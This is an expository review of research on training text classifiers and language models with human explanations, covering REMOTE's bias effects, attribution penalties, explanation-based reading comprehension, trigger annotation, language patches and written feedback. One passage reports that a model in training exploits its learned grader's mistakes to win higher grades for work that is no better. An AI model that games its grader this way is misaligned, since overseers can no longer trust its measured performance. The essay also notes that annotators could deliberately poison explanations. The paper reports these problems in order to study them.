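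Attribution scores also help more than interaction scores. In the HatEval experiment with advice only, attribution scores alone raised F1 from 29.5 to 36.8, and interaction scores alone raised it to 31.8. Using both raised it to 39.9, but the standard deviation was over 4 points, so the benefit of adding interaction scores is uncertain.

Soft matching contributed little on Gab. It added 41 posts in each experiment, and most of their labels were wrong. The number of correct labels follows from the reported precision, assuming that the soft matches include all the strict ones:

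| | HatEval to Gab | Stormfront to Gab | Music to film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict matches | 329 | 237 | 1,308 |
| Correct | 247 | 170 | 1,232 |
| Soft matches | 370 | 278 | 1,737 |
| Correct | 256 | 183 | 1,593 |
| Correct among those added | 9 of 41 | 13 of 41 | 361 of 429 |

The main version doesn't train on these extra labels, but it does apply the advice attached to them. In a harmless post, it is still reasonable to make "Sweden" neutral, but not to raise a word's contribution to hate.

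REMOTE also needs labelled data beyond what the annotation times cover. Yao and colleagues used a labelled development set from the target domain to choose the learning rate, penalty strength and matching threshold, and to decide when to stop training. The Gab set contains 2,766 posts, which would take about nine hours to label at the 12 seconds per label they measured, compared with 80 or 94 minutes for the explanations. The other methods used the same set, so the comparison is fair, but someone with only unlabelled posts could not reproduce the procedure.

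### Effects on bias

To measure bias, Yao and colleagues used 77,000 artificial sentences containing group identifiers, half of them toxic. The false positive rate is the share of harmless sentences that a classifier flags. Their measure adds up how far the rate for each identifier differs from the overall rate:

FPRD = Σ_t |FPR − FPR_t|

Lower is better, although a classifier that never flags anything would get a perfect zero.

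| Model and source | Before | Advice only | Advice and pseudo-labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large, HatEval | 124.3 | 55.5 | 15.3 | 98.0 |
| BERT-Large, Stormfront | 17.1 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 142.3 |
| BERT-Base, HatEval | 115.6 | 56.2 | 49.0 | 333.3 |
| BERT-Base, Stormfront | 16.0 | 12.6 | 34.6 | 115.0 |
| RoBERTa-Base, HatEval | 61.6 | 15.9 | 97.8 | 263.2 |
| RoBERTa-Base, Stormfront | 43.8 | 36.7 | 77.5 | 294.0 |

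Retraining with advice alone reduced bias in all six cases. Adding pseudo-labels left bias higher than before retraining in three of them, including both RoBERTa cases. The version with the best F1 is therefore not reliably fairer, though it is always less biased than a classifier trained on all the labels.

Part of the reason may be that Yao and colleagues chose their settings by F1 alone. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, instead chose the strength of their penalties by accuracy and fairness together. Penalising attribution to words about race, gender and religion then consistently narrowed the gaps between groups in how often classifiers missed hate speech. They also found that low attribution scores for such words are a poor guide to which of several classifiers is fairest, and that measuring bias directly works better.

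### Whether penalties change what a model relies on

Later studies of attribution penalties, two of them from Ren's lab, give mixed results. *ER-Test* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) trained sentiment classifiers to give high attribution scores to words that people had marked as important. Accuracy hardly changed on the kind of review used in training. On longer film reviews from another dataset, it was 89.8 per cent without the penalty and from 74.7 to 96.7 per cent with it, depending on the attribution method and the penalty formula.

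In *XMD*, Lee, Kadakia and colleagues (2022) replaced written explanations with clicks that set a word's target to 0 or 1. They simulated clicks telling a classifier to ignore group identifiers, then trained it on Stormfront and tested it on Gab. Accuracy was 64.5 per cent without the penalty and between 59.3 and 67.9 per cent with it.

A classifier may also satisfy the penalty without changing the words it relies on. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained a sentiment classifier to focus the attention in its top layer, a common attribution measure, on the words people had marked. The attention's agreement with those markings rose from 35.6 to 78.6, where 100 is perfect. But agreement measured by another attribution method, which traces the whole network, barely moved, from 58.5 to 58.4. When they applied a strict penalty across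 all layers, the classifier did change which words it relied on, but its F1 fell by 1.5 to 2.5 points on four new datasets.

REMOTE is probably less vulnerable to this, because SOC measures the output of the whole classifier rather than the activity of one layer. But Yao and colleagues illustrate the corrected behaviour with a heat-map from SOC, the same method they used in the penalty. A different attribution method would have been a better check.

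### Biased explanations

Explanations can also introduce bias. Because REMOTE applies each explanation to many texts, a single annotator could teach a classifier to ignore abuse of one group or to treat another group's name as hateful. Yao and colleagues warn that someone could do this deliberately, and say annotators should have to agree on explanations before anyone uses them. In their experiments, two annotators checked every explanation that a third had written, and all three agreed more than 90 per cent of the time. This kind of check can catch one careless or malicious annotator, but not a prejudice all three share.

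## Whether writing explanations is worth the cost

The largest time saving Ren's group has reported is in reading comprehension, where a program has to find the answer to a question in a paragraph. In *Teaching Machine Comprehension with Compositional Explanations*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2020) trained a model with 26 explanations, which took 65 minutes to write. The model reached an F1 of 70.1 on SQuAD, a large dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. F1 measures the overlap between the words in the program's answer and those in the correct one. Training on answers without explanations, collected in the same 65 minutes, gave an F1 of 16.4, and it took about 1,100 such answers to match the result from the explanations. Ye and colleagues therefore claim a 12-fold saving in annotation time, compared with about 7-fold for NExT on TACRED.

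### Finding answers with explanations

One SQuAD question is "When was Queen Victoria's funeral held?", and the paragraph contains "Her funeral was held on Saturday, 2 February". The annotator calls "funeral" X and "held" Y, then explains that X is at most three words before Y, that "on" comes directly before the answer, and that the answer should be a date because the question starts with "when".

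A parser like NExT's turns this into rules. Given the new question "When was Brazelton killed?", the program proposes "Brazelton" for X and "killed" for Y because they play similar grammatical roles. It looks for these phrases in the new paragraph, tries them with possible answers, and chooses the combination that fits the rules best. The paragraph says that Brazelton "was eventually tracked down and killed on Monday August 19, 1878". The gap between X and Y is slightly too long, so the same distance formula as in REMOTE gives the date a score of 0.94.

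The 26 explanations produced 424 strict matches and 1,048 soft ones. With BERT-Large, training on the strict matches alone gave an F1 of 38.4, and adding the soft matches raised it to 42.0. Letting the model label the remaining questions itself and training the matching modules along with it raised F1 to 70.1. Training on plain answers gave 16.4 without either of these steps, so part of the gap between 70.1 and 16.4 is due to the unlabelled questions rather than the explanations.

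Results were much lower on Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches. The best F1 was 41.1, with 36 explanations, and using 54 did not improve it. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because some of the explanations described similar things. They acknowledge that Natural Questions is the more realistic test. Search engines collect many questions that nobody has answered yet, whereas SQuAD's annotators wrote each question together with its answer.

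### Counting the discarded explanations

Most of the explanations that Ye and colleagues collected were unusable:

| | SQuAD | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 2,065 | 1,220 |
| Accepted | 570 | 343 |
| Parsed | 163 | 109 |
| Validated | 130 | 89 |

The researchers automatically rejected responses that ignored the instructions, for example by quoting words that were not in the paragraph. An explanation counts as validated if its rules find the right answer to the question it was written for.

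Workers took an average of 43 seconds to give an answer and 151 seconds to give an answer with an explanation. At that rate, 26 explanations take 65 minutes, so the claimed saving counts only the time spent on usable explanations.

Ye and colleagues don't calculate the saving with the discarded explanations included, but their figures allow a rough estimate. They collected 15.9 SQuAD explanations and accepted 4.4 for every one they validated. The table compares the total time, assuming 151 seconds per explanation, with the 13.1 hours needed for 1,100 plain answers.

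| Explanations counted | Number | Hours | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable only | 26 | 1.1 | 12-fold |
| All accepted | 114 | 4.8 | 2.7-fold |
| All collected | 413 | 17.3 | None |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, because many of the rejected responses may have taken little time. The form let workers enter "None" if they found a question too complicated to explain. The lab also paid only for accepted explanations, at $0.50 each.

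The 2.7-fold figure is harder to dismiss, even though Ye and colleagues were still building the parser while they collected the explanations, and a finished one might have wasted fewer. They made no further changes to the parser for Natural Questions, and it still parsed only 32 per cent of the accepted explanations there, compared with 29 per cent on SQuAD.

The time saved also depends on the model. With ALBERT, a newer language model than BERT, 26 explanations gave an F1 of 70.2, while 766 plain answers gave 71.4. Those answers would take 9.1 hours, so explanations save time by a factor of at most about 8, or 1.9 after counting all accepted explanations.

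These figures exclude the time the researchers spent designing the system. Ye and colleagues call this effort "non-trivial" but note that others can reuse the work, as they themselves did when they moved from SQuAD to Natural Questions. For someone with one small task, labelling a thousand examples may still be easier than adapting a parser.

### Wrong labels and narrow examples

Pseudo-labels are also less useful for training than the same number of human labels. To find out why, Ye and colleagues trained ALBERT on the questions that 52 explanations had matched, once with the pseudo-labels and once with human answers. They also trained it on an equal number of random questions with human answers.

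| Training data | Strict matches (766) | Strict and soft (3,095) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched questions, pseudo-labels | 58.1 | 59.8 |
| Matched questions, human answers | 64.3 | 71.6 |
| Random questions, human answers | 71.4 | 80.1 |

For strict matches, wrong labels lower F1 by about 6 points. F1 drops another 7 points because the matched questions are too similar to the ones annotators explained. Soft matching finds four times as many questions, but the extra ones add only 1.7 points with pseudo-labels. They would add 7.3 with human answers, so labelling errors remove most of their potential benefit.

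Explanations are therefore most useful when there are few labels. When Ye and colleagues added the matches from 52 explanations to ordinary SQuAD labels, the model improved when it had fewer than 5,000 labels. The benefit was marginal above 10,000.

### Highlighting words instead of writing sentences

An option that takes less work is to ask annotators only to highlight words. Lin, Lee and colleagues (2020) tried this in *TriggerNER*, another paper from Ren's group, for named entity recognition, the task of finding names in a text and identifying what kind of thing each one refers to. In one example, the words "had ... lunch at" show that "Rumble Fish" is a restaurant. Lin and colleagues call such a group of words a trigger.

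Crowd workers marked triggers in a fifth of the training sentences from CoNLL03, a dataset of news articles, and BC5CDR, a dataset of biomedical papers. The model learned to match triggers with similar phrases in new sentences, such as "per day" with "once daily". It didn't need a parser, so no information was lost in parsing.

| | CoNLL03 | BC5CDR |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of sentences, with triggers | 86.0 | 74.0 |
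| 30% of sentences, names only | 83.2 | 71.9 |
| 40% of sentences, names only | 84.2 | 72.7 |
| 50% of sentences, names only | 84.3 | 73.7 |
| 70% of sentences, names only | 86.1 | 76.1 |

Lin and colleagues estimate that marking triggers as well as names takes 1.5 times as long as marking names alone. Marking 20 per cent of the sentences with triggers would therefore take as long as marking 30 per cent without, and the triggers give a score 2 to 3 points higher. If triggers doubled the marking time, the gain would still be more than a point. However, the time estimate comes from a simulation, because the crowdsourcing platform could not measure working time accurately. Three workers also marked each trigger, and Lin and colleagues kept only the words that all three had chosen.

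Some of the same researchers soon concluded that even highlighting was too expensive. In *AutoTriggER*, Lee, Selvam and colleagues (2021) call the cost of collecting such information "generally prohibitive" and generate the triggers automatically. They first train a model on sentences with labelled names. They then use Sampling and Occlusion, the attribution method in REMOTE, to find the phrases that contribute most to recognising each name. The final model trains on two versions of each sentence, one with the name hidden and one with the triggers hidden, so that it learns to use both.

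With RoBERTa, automatic triggers did slightly better than human ones. On 5 per cent of the biomedical sentences, F1 was 76.9 with automatic triggers and 75.8 with human triggers, and on 20 per cent it was 84.2 and 83.9. Lee and colleagues found that, for the same annotation time, asking people to mark triggers from scratch may be no better than having them label more names. TriggerNER's advantage seems to depend partly on its older, weaker model. NExT's advantage similarly shrank with BERT.

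People can still help by checking the automatic triggers. When annotators marked each of five suggested triggers as relevant or irrelevant, performance improved further with more than 50 training sentences. AutoTriggER's main drawback is the computing time needed to train an extra model and score many phrases in every sentence.

### When explanations add information

An explanation can help a model only if it contains information the model lacks and can't easily learn from the labels. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, created an artificial task to study this. Each example is a list of 20 numbers, and the label depends on whether one number appears more often than another. A code at the start of the list determines which two numbers to compare. For instance, code 962 might mean checking whether 80 appears more often than 40.

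Each list's explanation gives the numbers that its code refers to. To classify a new list, the model retrieves explanations from earlier examples and reads them together with the list. With 5,000 training examples, accuracy was about 62 per cent without explanations and over 98 per cent with them. Without explanations, accuracy reached only 87 per cent even with ten times as many examples.

Hase and Bansal then tried the same method on e-SNLI, TACRED and SemEval, using NExT's own explanations for the last two. It brought no significant improvement on any of them. With 5,000 labelled TACRED sentences, accuracy was 84.2 per cent without explanations and 84.5 per cent with them, while doubling the number of labels raised it by 1.3 points.

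This is compatible with the results for NExT, which uses explanations to create labels where there are almost none. Hase and Bansal already had thousands of labels, and they gave the explanations to the model as text instead of turning them into rules. But their result suggests that the explanations contain little that a pretrained model can't learn from a few thousand labels.

Hase and Bansal list several other conditions for success. An explanation of one example has to be relevant to others, and the model has to be able to recognise which ones. In the artificial task, removing the code from the lists cut accuracy from 98.6 to 54.7 per cent. The model also has to know how to interpret the explanation. They tested this by adding a second, irrelevant pair of numbers that always pointed to the same label as the relevant pair during training. The model still used both pairs, even when the explanations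 named only the relevant one.

REMOTE doesn't depend on the model understanding the explanation, because its penalty acts directly on the attribution scores.

A more recent study found that training on explanations consistently helped, though not entirely because of their content. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to rate conversations for naturalness, comprehensiveness and staying on topic. Larger and similar-sized language models supplied both the ratings and the explanations. Adding explanations to the training data reduced the rating error in all 18 comparisons across six datasets. When the model was trained on all six datasets, the explanations reduced its mean squared error for naturalness by a third, from 0.0175 to 0.0117, on 500 conversations rated by human experts.

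Shah and colleagues also replaced the explanations with meaningless text. Random dictionary words helped little or not at all on several datasets. The real explanations with their words shuffled did consistently better than ratings alone, though not as well as the original explanations. Some of the benefit therefore comes from seeing relevant vocabulary, or from having more text to predict, which can keep a model from memorising the ratings. Explanations of why a rating was right helped about as much as explanations of how confident the rater was.

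Similar controls would be useful in studies with human explanations. Without them, an improvement could come from the extra words rather than the reasons they express. This is less of a concern for NExT, because matching words without the logical structure did much worse.

### Explanations without a parser

Language models have removed the need for a parser, which caused much of the waste in the reading-comprehension experiment. *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2022) was an early step in this direction. Its "patches" are corrections in plain English, such as "If food is described as bomb, then food is good".

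One part of their system estimates the probability g that the condition c applies to a text x. Another part, I, predicts the label using the patch's conclusion q. The system combines this with the original model's prediction f:

Fix(x) = g(x, c) · I(x, q) + (1 − g(x, c)) · f(x)

As an invented example, suppose the original model gives "The tacos were the bomb" a 0.3 probability of being positive. If g is 0.9 and I is 0.95, the corrected probability is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.885. For a review about an actual bomb, g should be close to zero, so the original prediction would barely change.

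Murty and colleagues taught the system to use patches by generating training examples from templates and replacing important words with invented ones such as "wug". The meaning of "wug" changed from example to example, so the system had to read the patch to find the right label. After this training, it could apply new patches without retraining. It could also handle general conditions, for example by recognising that a patch about food applies to pizza.

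One to six patches raised accuracy by about 1 to 4 points on two difficult groups of restaurant reviews. Seven patches raised F1 by about 7 points on a relation extraction task. Matching these gains took as many as 100 labelled examples. The patches are short, but Murty and colleagues had to look through 10 to 20 of the model's errors before writing the ones for the reviews.

Putting a patch in front of a review did not work well at the time. Murty and colleagues tested reviews that were positive about either the food or the service and negative about the other, with patches that specified which of the two should determine the label. The original model gave the requested label 52.1 per cent of the time. Adding the patch to its input raised this to 55.7 per cent, while the specially trained system reached 79.6 per cent. Current language models can follow such instructions directly, so a person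 can often correct them without further training.

This makes explanations easier to use, but it doesn't guarantee that they help. Hase and Bansal expected that models would need fewer explanations as they learned more, but could make more use of the ones they got as they understood language better.

### Training on written feedback

Researchers now also use written feedback to train models on tasks without a simple right answer. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained one small language model to write short stories and another to plan experiments in AI alignment. In place of a human expert, a stronger language model wrote a critique and a score for each sample.

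Having an expert judge every sample during training would be too expensive, so a copy of the small model learns to imitate the expert's critiques and scores, then grades the samples instead. After a while, the model being trained starts to exploit the grader's mistakes, getting higher grades for work the expert would not consider better. Ye and Benton therefore periodically collect new critiques and update the grader.

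For stories, this achieved about 80 per cent of the possible improvement with up to 20 times fewer expert judgements, and all of it with 3 times fewer. For experiment plans, it achieved the full improvement with 10 times fewer. Graders that learned only from the expert's scores were much easier to exploit, so the written critiques added something beyond the scores.

These savings are relative to a very large number of judgements. In another of Ye and Benton's story experiments, about 3,000 judgements were one-fiftieth of the full set, which implies a total of around 150,000. Even a 20-fold saving would then require about 7,500 critiques. A human expert could give many scores in the time it takes to write one detailed critique, but a language model wrote the critiques in this study, so it doesn't test whether they would be worth a person's extra time.

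Other methods train the model on the feedback itself. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) compares this to how image generators learn from captions. The model learns which responses go with which comments, and can then produce responses that fit a favourable comment. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of such methods, warns that models may learn to follow criticism even when it is wrong.

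### Judging explanations that models write

Ren's group has largely moved on from collecting human explanations for training. INK Lab now lists NExT and TriggerNER under "Earlier Research", and much of its recent work on explanations is about the ones language models write for people. One of its 2026 papers, for example, develops quality scores for explanations given by models that interpret images.

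*ELI-Why* (2025) tests whether language models can adapt explanations to readers with different levels of education. In user studies, explanations from models such as GPT-4 often failed to match the intended level and were especially uninformative for advanced learners. Automatic measures also showed that several families of models often wrote explanations of similar complexity for different levels. The researchers suggest using measures of how well an explanation teaches its reader as a training signal for future models.
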